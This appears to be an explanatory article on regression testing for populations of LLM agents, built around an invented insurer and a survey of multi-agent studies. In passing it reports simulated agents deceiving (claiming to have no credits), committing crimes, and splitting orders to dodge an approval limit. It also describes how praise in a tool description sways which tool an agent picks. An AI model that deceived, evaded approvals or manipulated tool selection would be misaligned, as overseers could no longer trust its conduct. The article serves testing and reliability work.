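# Regression testing for AI agent populations: checking that a new agent does not change the behaviour of agents already in production

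## How a new agent can change agents that nobody touched

Regression testing for AI agent populations is the practice of checking that the AI agents an organisation already runs still behave as they should after it adds another agent or changes one. The name comes from software engineering, where a regression is, roughly, a fault that a change brings into something that used to work. (For agents the word has competing meanings, which a later section sorts out.)

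An LLM agent is a program that turns the text a large language model produces into actions. A prompt gives the model standing instructions, tools let it query a database or make a payment, and memory carries information from one step or case to the next. A control loop passes the result of each tool call back to the model, which then produces the next step, until the task is finished. Engineers call everything around the model the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

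Organisations that start with one agent tend to end up with several, often because separate departments automate their own work. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, gives the example of a personnel agent that processes new hires and must coordinate with an IT agent that grants access and a finance agent that sets up pay. An organisation's estate is all the agents it has in production, together with the tools, data and queues they share. A newcomer is an agent that joins the estate, or a changed version of one already there. An incumbent is an agent already in production that nobody has altered.

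### Why an incumbent's own tests can pass

Regression testing re-runs earlier tests after a change. According to the *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024) from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board, which certifies software testers, a change can cause damage in the changed component, in other components of the same system or in other connected systems. The syllabus recommends an impact analysis beforehand to decide how much to test. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-1, which the testing firm imbus quotes in its entry *regression testing*, also includes changes to a test item's "operational environment" among the reasons for regression testing. By either definition, adding a new agent is a reason to re-test the existing agents around it.

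Writing on agents usually recommends regression tests only when the agent itself changes. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends them after any change to an agent's components, such as its prompt, knowledge base, tools or model. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for regression testing of agents, similarly starts from changes to prompts, tools, models and orchestration logic. This is sound advice for the agent that changed, but adding a new agent changes none of these things in the existing agents, so a team following the advice would not re-run their tests.

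Rerunning the incumbents' old tests would not help much. Anthropic describes regression evaluations as checks that an agent still handles the tasks it used to handle, with a pass rate near 100%, and notes that teams can track such measures on a static bank of tasks. A static bank holds inputs collected before the new agent existed. Write an incumbent's output y as a draw from a distribution P(y | a, x, e), where a is the agent itself, x is its input and e is its surroundings, meaning the records it can read, the other agents it can call and the capacity left over for it. The output is a draw from a distribution because a language model can answer the same input differently each time. The old tests estimate P(y | a, x_old, e_old), where x_old and e_old are the inputs and surroundings from before the new agent arrived. The new agent changes x, e or both, but not a. The incumbent therefore still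 passes, and the result is correct, but only for conditions it no longer works in.

ISTQB calls this sort of test component testing and distinguishes it from integration testing, which tests the interfaces between components or systems. When a population gains an agent, it needs integration testing, even for the agents whose code has not changed.

### Two earlier encounters with the problem

Telephone engineers encountered this problem decades before language models. In their vocabulary, a feature is an added piece of functionality, such as call waiting or call forwarding, and a feature interaction is any way in which features modify or influence one another in defining what the whole system does. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, describes an office that introduces a Mobility service. When Alice signs up, her office number forwards calls to the service, which forwards them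 to the location listed in her personal data. If that location is her office, each call loops between the office number and the service, even though call forwarding works exactly as it did before.

Such interactions were common. Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, examined eight everyday telephone features and found that 20 of the 28 possible pairs had specified interactions, 37 in all. These were interactions that somebody had already written down, and they were not necessarily faults. *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989), a Bell Labs paper, proposes a laborious method for finding interactions, which is to go through the existing features one by one and work out how the new service should behave with each, provided that "the new service is well understood". That condition is hard to meet for an agent whose behaviour depends on a prompt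 in ordinary English and a model that nobody can fully predict.

Zave also insists that some interactions are good, and that the line between good and bad is often subjective. Both points apply to agents. A shift, which is any measurable change the newcomer causes in an incumbent's behaviour, may be an improvement.

The other precedent comes from machine-learning engineering. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, calls the effect CACE, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In a single model with input features x1 to xn, a change in the distribution of x1 may change the weight or use of all the other features. Adding a feature can do the same. The paper extends this idea to systems that feed one another. A downstream model is probably fitted to the errors in the signal it consumes, so silently correcting that signal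 can make the model worse.

This carries over only imperfectly to LLM agents, because an agent already in production does not normally retrain on what other agents produce. But its engineers tuned its prompt by trying it on the inputs it had at the time and rewording it until the results looked right. That is also a kind of fitting, and a better input can disrupt it just as easily.

### An insurer adds a sixth agent

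An invented insurer runs five claims agents, and all figures given for it are illustrative.

| Agent | Reads | Does | Passes its result to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Claim form and attachments | Creates the claim record, files the documents | Triage |
| Triage | Claim record, documents | Chooses the fast track or the full track | Payments (fast track) or fraud check (full track) |
| Fraud check | Claim record, documents, past claims | Clears the claim or refers it to a human investigator | Payments or the investigators' queue |
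| Payments | Claim record, stored notes on the claimant | Pays claims up to £5,000, sends larger ones to a person | Customer letters |
| Customer letters | The whole claim record | Writes to the claimant | The claimant, with a copy to the document store |

The five agents share a claims database, a document store and one account with a model provider. They also share a registry, which lists and briefly describes the tools and agents that each of them may call. For instance, the triage agent can call the fraud-check agent to assess an odd document before choosing a track.

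The new agent is a summariser that reads the documents after intake has filed them and writes a one-page summary into the claim record. It also has an entry in the registry, so any other agent can call it with a question about a document. Nobody edits the existing agents' prompts or code, but these agents already read the claim record and load the registry, so the summary and the new entry become part of their input.

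### The channels of influence

A channel of influence is a route by which one agent can affect another. The simplest is a direct message. Suppose the fraud check used to read repair reports in full, but now calls the summariser on a 14-page report. The summary covers the parts, the labour and the total, but omits the date of the estimate, which is two days before the accident. The fraud check's instruction about dates still works, but it never receives the date, so it clears a claim that it would previously have referred to an investigator.

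An agent can also misunderstand a message that arrives intact. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger but not ready for full load. An agent that writes public announcements takes the word to mean repaired and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a worse blackout.

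A new agent can change another agent's behaviour through a shared record, without sending it a message. The summariser notes in the claim record that the claimant's account differs from the police report. The customer letters agent, which reads the whole record, mentions the discrepancy in a routine letter to an honest customer. Sculley and colleagues call such a reader an undeclared consumer, meaning a system that uses another system's output when the other system's owners have no record of that use. They say undeclared consumers are hard to detect unless engineers have designed against them, for example with access restrictions. Shared memory can cause similar problems, and new entries can also displace old ones from what an agent retrieves. If the payments agent retrieves the five stored notes most relevant to a claimant, and new summaries fill three of those places, an older note to pay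 the claimant's solicitor may drop out and the money goes to the wrong account.

A new agent can take work away from an existing one by changing where other agents send their requests. The summariser's registry entry says it provides expert analysis of any claim document. When triage was unsure about a medical file, it used to consult the fraud check. Now it consults the summariser, gets a tidy page back and puts the claim on the fast track. There is decent evidence that wording alone can cause this kind of change. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports that adding one sentence calling a tool the most effective for its purpose raised its use more than sevenfold compared with an identical tool that kept the original description. The effect held for both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, and combining edits raised use more than elevenfold.

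*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) measured how praise and list position each affect which tool a model picks. In each trial, a model received one request and two tool listings and had to call exactly one of the tools. Combining four kinds of praise, none with any checkable content, raised a tool's share of picks by about 43 percentage points. When the listings were identical, the first tool's share was about 72 points higher than the second's. Adding an entry to a registry can therefore affect the tools below it, because their positions change even if their text stays the same. Even with praise, the models never chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, but they did choose tools whose numerical limits were too low. The smaller of the two models did so in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with it. The same error could lead an insurer's agent to send a long file to a summariser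 that reads only the first 50 pages.

These results come from two small OpenAI models choosing between two tools, and Wang calls them provisional until a blind rating of the phrases is complete. Neither paper tested a population of agents in production. The direction of the effect also varied between models in Wang's exploratory trials, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second place in the list. The size of the effect on a given existing agent is therefore unknown before a test, though some effect looks likely wherever two entries overlap.

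Agents can also affect each other through a shared limit without exchanging any content. Suppose the insurer's account allows 600 model calls a minute. The five existing agents peak at 450 on a Monday morning, and the summariser adds 250, so the provider starts refusing calls. The fraud check's harness retries twice and then, as designed, skips the optional search of past claims, so more doubtful claims get through on Mondays. Budgets and deadlines can have the same effect, since an agent with less time or money left for a claim may skip a step. Zave lists conflict over a shared resource among the common causes of feature interaction, and Reid and colleagues raise the same concern about departmental agents that draw on limited resources.

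A change in the mix of cases an agent receives can be mistaken for a change in the agent's behaviour. Suppose the fraud check used to receive 1,000 claims a week, 800 simple and 200 complex. It referred 2% of the simple claims and 30% of the complex ones to investigators, which made 76 referrals (16 + 60), a rate of 7.6%. Now that triage has summaries to work from, it sends 500 of the simple claims down the fast track. The fraud check receives the remaining 300 simple claims and 200 complex ones, and refers 66 of the 500 (6 + 60), or 13.2%. Its referral rate has nearly doubled, although it treats each claim exactly as it did before. Someone watching a dashboard would suspect the fraud check, but the more worrying change is at the payments agent, which now pays 500 claims a week that no fraud check has screened.

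Finally, an agent's output can affect its own later behaviour through other agents. Suppose the summariser misreads a policy and gives the customer's excess, the part of a loss that the customer bears, as £250 when it is £500. The letters agent puts £250 in a letter and files a copy. When the claimant replies, the summariser rereads the documents, finds £250 in the insurer's own letter and repeats the figure, now with the letter to support it. The letters agent would have stopped over a figure that conflicted with the policy, but it now has two documents that agree, so it confirms the wrong amount. Sculley and colleagues describe such hidden feedback loops, in which two systems influence each other indirectly through the world. Their example is a web page on which one system picks the products and another picks the reviews. Improving either system changes what users click, which changes how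 the other behaves. A loop like the insurer's takes several days and several letters to form, so a test that handles each claim once would miss it.

### Safe agents and safe collections

Reid and colleagues write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." They consider only agents controlled by a single organisation, as the insurer's are, and describe six ways such a collection can fail.

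Cascading reliability failures begin when one agent makes a mistake and the agents after it accept it and build on it. In one example, a forecasting agent reads 10.5K units on a chart as 105K, and agents for procurement, production and logistics commit millions based on that figure. Inter-agent communication failures occur when meaning is lost or misread between agents, as with the substation. Monoculture collapse can occur when agents run on the same or similar models and therefore share blind spots. Five fraud-detection agents built on one base model may all miss the same new scheme, and their agreement can then be mistaken for confidence.

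Conformity bias occurs when agents reinforce a claim because others have made it, until a weak guess becomes a consensus. Deficient theory of mind means an agent acts on wrong assumptions about what other agents know or will do. For example, an inventory agent orders heavily for a forecast surge in demand while a pricing agent, acting on the same forecast, raises prices until the demand disappears. Mixed motive dynamics arise when agents pursue conflicting targets. In a hypothetical example from the report, a stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999 because a cash-flow agent requires approval for anything over $10,000.

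Most of these need a channel like the insurer's, but monoculture does not. If the summariser and the fraud check run on the same model, both can overlook the same forged invoice without either influencing the other. Adding the new agent then gives the insurer two readings with the same weakness, which it may believe are independent.

The report's worked examples are invented, and it claims only that well-tested agents are not guaranteed to work well together. A single counterexample would be enough to show that, but the report leaves open how often such systems fail or how badly. Its rule on re-testing is less strict than its argument. The report asks practitioners to analyse the system as a whole and warns that a new model version can fundamentally change how a multi-agent system behaves. Yet the explicit rule, in a footnote, is that any agent that has received a software update requires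 re-testing. An insurer that followed the footnote alone would re-test the summariser but not the other five agents.

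## What experiments show about newcomers and mixed populations

Whether the insurer could safely leave those five agents untested depends on how much an agent's behaviour changes when the agents around it change. Researchers have mostly studied this in simulated populations, usually by comparing groups with different make-ups. Hardly anyone has added one agent to an existing group and measured how the others responded, so most of the evidence is indirect. The results also vary by model, from barely any change to quite different behaviour.

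### The same model in different company

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten LLM agents. The agents had long-term memories, more than 120 tools, and roles such as explorer or conflict mediator. They spent credits to keep up their energy and died if it ran out. They could also vote on new rules, which needed 70% approval. Every town had the same starting conditions and the same rules against theft, violence, arson and deception. Four towns each used a single model. The fifth had three agents on Gemini 3 Flash, three on Grok 4.1 Fast, two on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two on GPT-5-mini.

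| Town | Alive after 15 days | Recorded crimes (punches, thefts, arson) | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 of 10 | None | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini | 10 of 10 | Rose steadily throughout | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour |
| Grok | 0 of 10, all dead within four days | Rose fast until the agents died | Few proposals, mostly approved |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | Close to none | No votes |
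| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 237; rose fast, then levelled off | Most votes of any town, around 55% in favour |

These totals compare whole towns, but for regression testing it is more useful to know how one model's behaviour changed when its neighbours changed. Akkil and colleagues measured this as the share of an agent's actions that broke an explicit rule.

| Model | In a town of its own | In the mixed town |
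|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

They call the pattern normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the population around it. They think a mostly law-abiding majority restrained the Grok agents. They warn that a model that passes safety tests alone may behave unsafely among other vendors' models, and they recommend testing in representative mixtures of models.

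The figures support this only in part. Claude's increase consists of three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one agent, which is too few to support a conclusion. Grok's fall is large, but its neighbours were not the only thing that changed. Grok filled all ten roles in its own town but only three in the mixed town (scientist, capability architect and intelligence specialist). Its own town also died out within four days, so the comparison is between a short, violent period and one that may have been much longer. Gemini's average combines agents that behaved very differently. Two of its three agents in the mixed town committed 216 of the 237 violations, and the third committed three.

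The direction of a change can also depend on the measure. Being in a mixed town made Claude agents look slightly worse on crime but somewhat better on honesty. The Claude town had no recorded crimes, but it had 18 confirmed deceptions, the most of any town. In each case, an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none when the ledger showed it had some. In the mixed town, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 12 deceptions, ten by Gemini agents and none by Claude agents. The two Claude agents in the mixed town would have produced about four if they had deceived at the same rate as the ten in the Claude town.

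There are other reasons for caution. The researchers work for Emergence AI, which built the platform. They report one representative run per town, say that repeats gave similar outcomes with different numbers, and make no statistical claims about the models. The prompt also suggested misconduct by listing punching and intimidating other agents among the ways to regain influence, although it noted that violence was criminal. No agent joined a town that was already running. The mixed town approved a proposal for a new member, but the new member never appeared.

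A smaller experiment found much less effect for some models. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025) had groups of eight agents play 16 rounds of a public goods game. In each round an agent could pay $0.05 per neighbour to give each one $0.10, or keep its money. They compared groups running on one model with groups that had two agents on each of four models, on three kinds of network.

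Mistral agents always cooperated in groups made up only of Mistral agents, and did so in 94–100% of rounds in mixed groups. Mixing changed Llama3's cooperation rate by at most three percentage points and lowered Phi3's by four to nine. The largest change was in Gemma3, whose rate rose from 19% to 44% in a small-world network, where most links are local and a few reach across the group. It rose by only five or six points in the other two networks, so the network's structure seems to have mattered as much as which models were in the group.

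Fardnia and colleagues averaged these rates over several runs but gave no error ranges, so the small differences may be noise. The wording of the instructions had a larger effect than the other agents in the group had on most of the models. Cooperation was 65% with a neutral prompt and 93% with one that asked agents to maximise the wealth of society.

### Replacing one trader out of six

The experiment closest to the insurer's situation took place in a simulated asset market. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, had six LLM agents forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods. The agents earned more for accurate forecasts, but the forecasts also set the price:

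price now = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

Here 3 is the average dividend and 0.05 is the interest rate. The asset's fundamental value is 3 / 0.05 = 60, and if every agent forecasts 60, the price is 60. If they all forecast a higher price, the price rises toward their forecast. The agents exchanged no messages and saw only past prices and their own results, so they could influence each other only through the price, but that influence can still be strong. If five agents forecast 500, the price is about 479 when the sixth also forecasts 500 and about 409 when it forecasts 60.

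Six copies of Qwen3-14B produced a bubble every time. The researchers define a bubble as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row. With six copies of Gemini 3 Flash, the price stayed at 60, and with six copies of GPT-5 Mini, it stayed very close to 60. The researchers then replaced one of the six Qwen agents.

| Sixth trader | Average periods for the bubble to form | Average periods for the price to fall below half its peak |
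|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 6.60 | 8.58 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.14 | 5.86 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 9.23 | 9.17 |

Both replacements began by forecasting 60 and then switched to following the trend. Gemini's written justifications included predictions of what the other traders would forecast, and it earned an average of 535.5 per period, against 320.1 for GPT-5 Mini. The five Qwen agents earned slightly less alongside Gemini (387.9) than alongside GPT-5 Mini (405.8). The two models had looked almost identical in markets of their own, but one made the Qwen group's bubbles sharper and the other slowed them down, so testing the newcomer by itself would not have shown which effect to expect.

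The newcomer replaced an existing agent, so the group stayed the same size. Its arrival changed the shape of the bubbles but did not prevent them. Gemini may also have had an unfair advantage, because its training data may have included descriptions of the original 2008 experiment with human traders. It sometimes cited the price equation, which was not in its prompt.

Saxena and colleagues also built a market from six different models. When each model traded only with copies of itself, two always formed bubbles and four never did. The researchers ran the mixed market 50 times, changing only the random seed, and a bubble formed in 26 runs. Fifteen of the other runs stayed calm, and nine were volatile without reaching a bubble. Six of the bubble runs were fairly calm in the first half, so a test that stopped at period 25 would probably have passed them.

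This is a serious problem for anyone who compares one run of a group before a change with one run after it. If a market forms bubbles in 52% of runs, then about half the time a bubble will form in only one of two runs of the same market (2 × 0.52 × 0.48 ≈ 0.50). Nearly all the single-model markets were consistent by comparison, although Qwen3-32B formed bubbles in only 40% of runs. The researchers studied only one market of this kind. Mixing models does not always make a group erratic, since the markets with five Qwen agents formed bubbles in every run.

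### Joining a group that has already settled

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, introduced newcomers into an established group. Their agents played a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list, gaining points for a match and losing points otherwise. Each agent remembered its last five turns, and the prompt did not mention a wider population. Groups of 24 still settled on one name, usually within 15 rounds.

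The researchers then took groups that had long agreed on a name and introduced a committed minority, agents that always used a different name. A minority above a certain size converted the whole population, while with a smaller one the two names coexisted. In theoretical models, this threshold is 10–40% of the population, and controlled experiments with people support a figure of 25%. Ashery and colleagues found that for LLM agents the threshold varied with the model and with the established name, since groups gave up some names far more easily than others.

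These percentages don't apply directly to the insurer, where one newcomer among six agents makes up 17% of the population. Agents in the naming game meet at random, so a minority of 17% accounts for roughly 17% of encounters. At the insurer, the summariser's text appears in every claim record, so the agents that read the record encounter it on every claim. A newcomer's influence probably depends on its share of what an incumbent reads, which can be very large even for a single agent.

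A newcomer with a fixed prompt and no memory of past claims also resembles a committed agent, because it never adapts to its neighbours. Suppose the insurer's agents have always written "leak" for a common kind of water damage, but the new summariser always writes "escape of water". The triage agent sees the new phrase in every record and starts using it in its own notes. When the fraud check searches past claims for that phrase, it misses years of earlier claims recorded as "leak". Unlike the agents in the naming game, the insurer's agents earn no points for matching, so the pull towards a shared term may be weaker.

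In the naming game, agents with an empty memory showed no preference between two names, but by their third turn a preference had appeared with every model. For example, Ashery and colleagues compared two memories that were identical except that the names M and Q had swapped places. An agent without a bias would have been as likely to choose M with one memory as Q with the other, but the probabilities were 0.848 and 0.451. A test that starts every agent with an empty memory would miss this bias, because the bias depends on histories that agents acquire by interacting.

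A disruptive minority does not always have much effect. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, studied networks of more than 600 agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent does better by defecting but all do better if they all cooperate. When the researchers made a fifth of the agents choose at random, cooperation still fell early and then levelled off. Random choices favour neither option, which may be why they disturbed this pattern less than a minority that always makes the same choice. But the researchers picked 20% partly because it preserved the pattern's overall shape, and higher fractions distorted it more, so this is weak evidence that populations can withstand a disruptive minority.

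The study's main result is that averages can hide differences in how individuals behave. In one network, the average cooperation rate was 29% for LLM agents and 37% for people, and the two rates changed similarly over time. But individual rates had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points among people and seven among LLM agents. A total across all production agents could likewise stay level while one existing agent gets worse and another improves.

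The number of newcomers may matter in ways that are hard to extrapolate. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that a small proportion of AI agents adapted to people's conventions and helped the group agree. An intermediate proportion made agreement less stable, and a high proportion restored stable agreement around conventions that came from the agents. The groups included both people and agents, so the finding applies most directly where staff and agents work together. If something similar happens among agents alone, finding that a sixth agent is safe to add gives little assurance that a ninth will be.

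### Specialists among generalists

The insurer's summariser is a specialist and may well run on a different model from the other agents. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of a different model and a different job title separately. They placed 48 agents in a network and asked each whether a medical statement (for example, that terbutaline is indicated for asthma) was correct, incorrect or neither. In each of ten further rounds, every agent saw how many of its neighbours agreed, disagreed or were unsure, and answered again.

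The generalists all ran on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The specialists ran on 14 models of the same family and size, which their developers had trained further on material such as clinical texts or cybersecurity reports. The study compared four arrangements: identical generalists, generalists with random job titles, a mixture of generalists and specialists with random titles, and the same mixture with titles that matched the specialists' training. Testing each arrangement with every combination of 20 statements and 32 networks took 2,560 runs.

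The main measure was the change in consensus (the share of agents giving the most common answer). Consensus rose by about 0.18 in groups with specialists and random titles, and by about 0.035 in groups of generalists with random titles. Savcisens and colleagues report a Cohen's d of 1.41, which means the two averages differ by 1.41 times the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results spread. The difference of 0.145 therefore implies a standard deviation of about 0.10. If both sets of results followed bell curves of equal width, about 92% of runs with specialists would show a bigger rise than the average run without them.

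That is a large effect, but it does not mean that specialists made the groups more united. Groups with specialists began with an average consensus of only 0.70, because different models gave different answers at the start, and ended at roughly 0.88, still below the generalist groups. Of the runs with generalists and random titles, 65% began in complete agreement, so their consensus could not rise, and part of the d reflects this difference in how much room each group had to move. The d also covers the whole population, so it does not measure how far the remaining generalists changed their answers, which a regression tester would need to know.

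Job titles had much less effect. Giving the generalists different titles roughly doubled how much they revised their answers in each round, but their answers mostly moved back and forth. The effect on consensus was not statistically significant (d = 0.41, p = 0.066), though the high starting consensus limited this comparison too. Matching titles to expertise had no detectable effect on consensus (d = −0.29, p = 0.19). No specialist came to dominate, since differences between agents accounted for less than 6% of the variation in influence.

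For the insurer, this suggests that a new agent that runs on a different model deserves more attention than one that differs only in its title. Wording could still cause harm in production, where a registry description can redirect requests across a population of agents. The experiment could not test this because its agents had no tools and could not choose whom to consult.

### A manager for the shopkeeper

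Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is a rare case of an agent joining another that was already doing a real job. Claudius, a version of Anthropic's Claude model, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase it lost money, partly because it gave discounts and free items to almost anyone who asked. For the second phase Anthropic added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets, received reports and decided on requests for lenient treatment of customers.

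The manager was meant to curb discounts and free items. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the entire revenue from a sale. The manager refused more than 100 requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many. Anyone who checked only the discounts would have judged the manager a success and missed that much of the generosity had moved to refunds and credits.

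Some nights the two agents also exchanged messages until morning about "eternal transcendence", which neither their targets nor their instructions called for. Anthropic eventually stopped this with firmer prompts. It concluded that the manager had not helped much and might have been a hindrance, partly because it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, both agents were ready to sign, and a member of staff had to tell them that US law forbids such contracts. A second newcomer, which designed and sold merchandise, worked out better. Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

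These results don't isolate the manager's effect. During the same phase, Anthropic upgraded Claudius's model, rewrote its instructions, gave it new tools and opened more shops, and Claudius's colleagues grew tired of pressing it for deals. There was also no parallel shop without a manager. Some of what changed after the manager arrived might have happened anyway.

### What a business can take from this

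The insurer's agents do not meet at random, earn points for agreeing or vote on one another's survival, so the effect sizes from the naming game and the simulated towns are a poor guide to what the insurer should expect. An agent with a narrow task, few tools and a fixed output format has fewer ways to change than a resident of a simulated town. Most of the simulations used small or inexpensive models, and a more capable model might be less influenced by its neighbours or, like Gemini in the asset market, adapt to them faster.

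The asset market is a closer match in one respect, because its agents affected each other through a shared record without conversing, much as the insurer's agents do through the claim record. Project Vend resembles a business because the newcomer had a defined role and real customers were affected by the results. The insurer can't take planning figures from either experiment, but it could plausibly see the kinds of change they describe.

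Researchers disagree about whether such changes can be predicted without running the whole group. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an experimenter can describe a social situation to a single agent and query it many times to estimate the probability of each answer. When every agent can interact with every other, mean-field theory can then predict the group's behaviour from these probabilities by replacing the many individual influences on an agent with their average. The probabilities have to be measured for the right group size, because LLM agents follow a majority less strongly as the group grows.

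*When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) concludes, by contrast, that changes in a system of LLM agents cannot be calculated in advance, and that researchers need to run controlled interactions and compare them with an explicit reference condition. An LLM agent's response depends on a context made up of its instructions, its memory, the task and any text it receives from other agents. This context changes with every exchange, and the agent has no stored opinion that a formula could update.

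The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the mean-field approach works best when a single quantity, such as the share of agents using a name, sums up an agent's surroundings. The insurer's agents instead read free text from particular neighbours. Its engineers could still measure the fraud check's direct response to the summary by running it on the same claim many times, with and without the summary, and comparing how often it refers the claim to an investigator. But if triage had stopped sending such claims to the fraud check, they would find out only by running the agents together.

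## Deciding what counts as a regression

Before the insurer's engineers run any agents together, they need to agree on which differences would count as regressions caused by the summariser. In ordinary software, a regression is something that used to work and now fails. That definition relies on three assumptions that do not hold for agents: the same input always gives the same output, a tester can tell a right output from a wrong one, and a component nobody edited should behave as before.

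Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary when the agent stays the same. They ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software-repair tasks, using three models and two harnesses. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs. Setting the temperature (which controls randomness in a model's output) to zero did not help, because rounding and the way servers batch requests still cause small differences, which grow as the agent works. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but only 15.5% in all of five attempts and 52.9% in at least one. For the 37% of tasks it solved in some attempts but not others, whether the agent "worked before" depends on which attempt someone checked. Results on office tasks can vary as widely. *SaaS-Bench* (2026)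 reports that one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

Many outputs also have no single right form. The letters agent can explain a delay to a claimant in many acceptable ways, so a word-by-word comparison will nearly always find a difference.

Sometimes an agent already in production should change its behaviour. If the new summary shows that a repair estimate predates the accident, the fraud check should refer a claim that it used to clear.

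### Five definitions

| A regression is... | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Any changed output | Every visible difference | Whether the difference matters; outputs that should have changed and did not |
| A fall in the pass rate larger than δ | A general decline | Losses that gains elsewhere cancel out |
| A case that goes from right to wrong | Individual losses behind a steady average | On single runs, the difference between a real change and noise |
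| A fall within a meaningful group of cases | Harm concentrated in one kind of case | Groups that nobody thought to define |
| A breach of a written contract | Forbidden actions, even when the answer is right | Anything that nobody wrote down |

*AgentAssay* sets the first two definitions side by side. Traditional testing reports a regression when f′(x) ≠ f(x), meaning that the new output differs from the old one. For agents the framework substitutes

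p_new < p_base − δ

where p is the probability of an acceptable result and δ is the tolerance, the largest worsening that the incumbent's owner accepts. Exact comparison still suits a few fields, such as the payee and amount of a payment, once an engineer has confirmed that the newcomer gives no reason to alter them. For nearly everything else it raises too many false alarms.

The pass rate has the opposite weakness. Suppose the insurer takes 1,000 past claims for which investigators have established the correct decision, and runs the fraud check on them with and without the summariser. The fraud check decides 930 correctly without the summariser and 932 with it. With δ set at two percentage points, the summariser passes, even though the fraud check now gets 30 claims wrong that it used to get right, and 32 right that it used to get wrong.

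### Right answers that turn wrong

Researchers who study model updates call those 30 cases negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) examines them in image classifiers and gives the example of a photo collection whose improved software makes new mistakes on old photos. The paper points out that a better average does not protect whatever processes the output next. The same concern applies when one agent's output feeds another agent.

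Their negative flip rate divides the flips by all cases, which gives the insurer 30/1,000, or 3.0%. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the cases that the old version got right, which gives 30/930, or 3.2%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides by the new version's errors and calls the result the negative flip impact, which for the insurer is 30/68, or 44%. Anyone who quotes a flip rate should therefore give the denominator.

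None of these figures shows that the summariser did any harm. If the insurer ran the fraud check twice with no change, and every claim had an independent 93% chance of a correct decision each time, the chance of a claim being right the first time and wrong the second would be 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.0651, or about 65 claims in 1,000. Negative flip impact is usually read as the share of errors that the organisation could have avoided by not updating, yet here it would be about 93% (65 of the 70 expected errors) with no update.

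Sixty-five is the most that noise would produce on average at this level of accuracy, because equal chances are the worst case. If claim i has its own chance p_i, and the chances average p̄, the expected flip rate between two identical runs is

p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p)

where Var(p) is the variance of the chances across claims. If the fraud check always gets 930 claims right and always gets the other 70 wrong, the variance cancels the first term and no claim flips. Two identical runs can thus produce anything from zero to about 65 flips on average, and the insurer's 30 could be all noise or all real.

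Real agents fall at very different points in that range. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran a computer-use agent five times on variants of 50 tasks. The agent fully completed 42 tasks in every run and two tasks in four of the five runs, and it never fully completed the other six. An average pair of runs would therefore show about eight negative flips per 1,000 tasks, compared with 112 if every task had the same chance of success. The agent in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) was much less consistent. Of the 24 tasks it passed at least once in repeated runs, it passed only 12 every time.

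The insurer can run the estate twice without the summariser and count how many fraud-check results flip between the runs. If about 30 flip here too, the original count is no evidence against the summariser. If 14 flip, about 16 of the original flips need an explanation, though both counts would vary if the engineers repeated the runs.

They also need repeated runs of each claim. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) points out that a flip between single runs may be noise, and that a case that does not flip may still have shifted. If a claim's chance of a correct decision falls from 95% to 60%, a single run before the change and a single run after it will both be correct 57% of the time (0.95 × 0.60). Ten runs before and ten after would probably reveal the fall.

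Repeating the runs also corrects a bias in the usual way of counting flips. Some of the 930 claims that were right in one saved run were right by luck, and a few of those will go wrong next time whatever the insurer changes. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* found this pattern in benchmark records, where tasks marked as passes tended to do worse on repeat and tasks marked as failures tended to do better.

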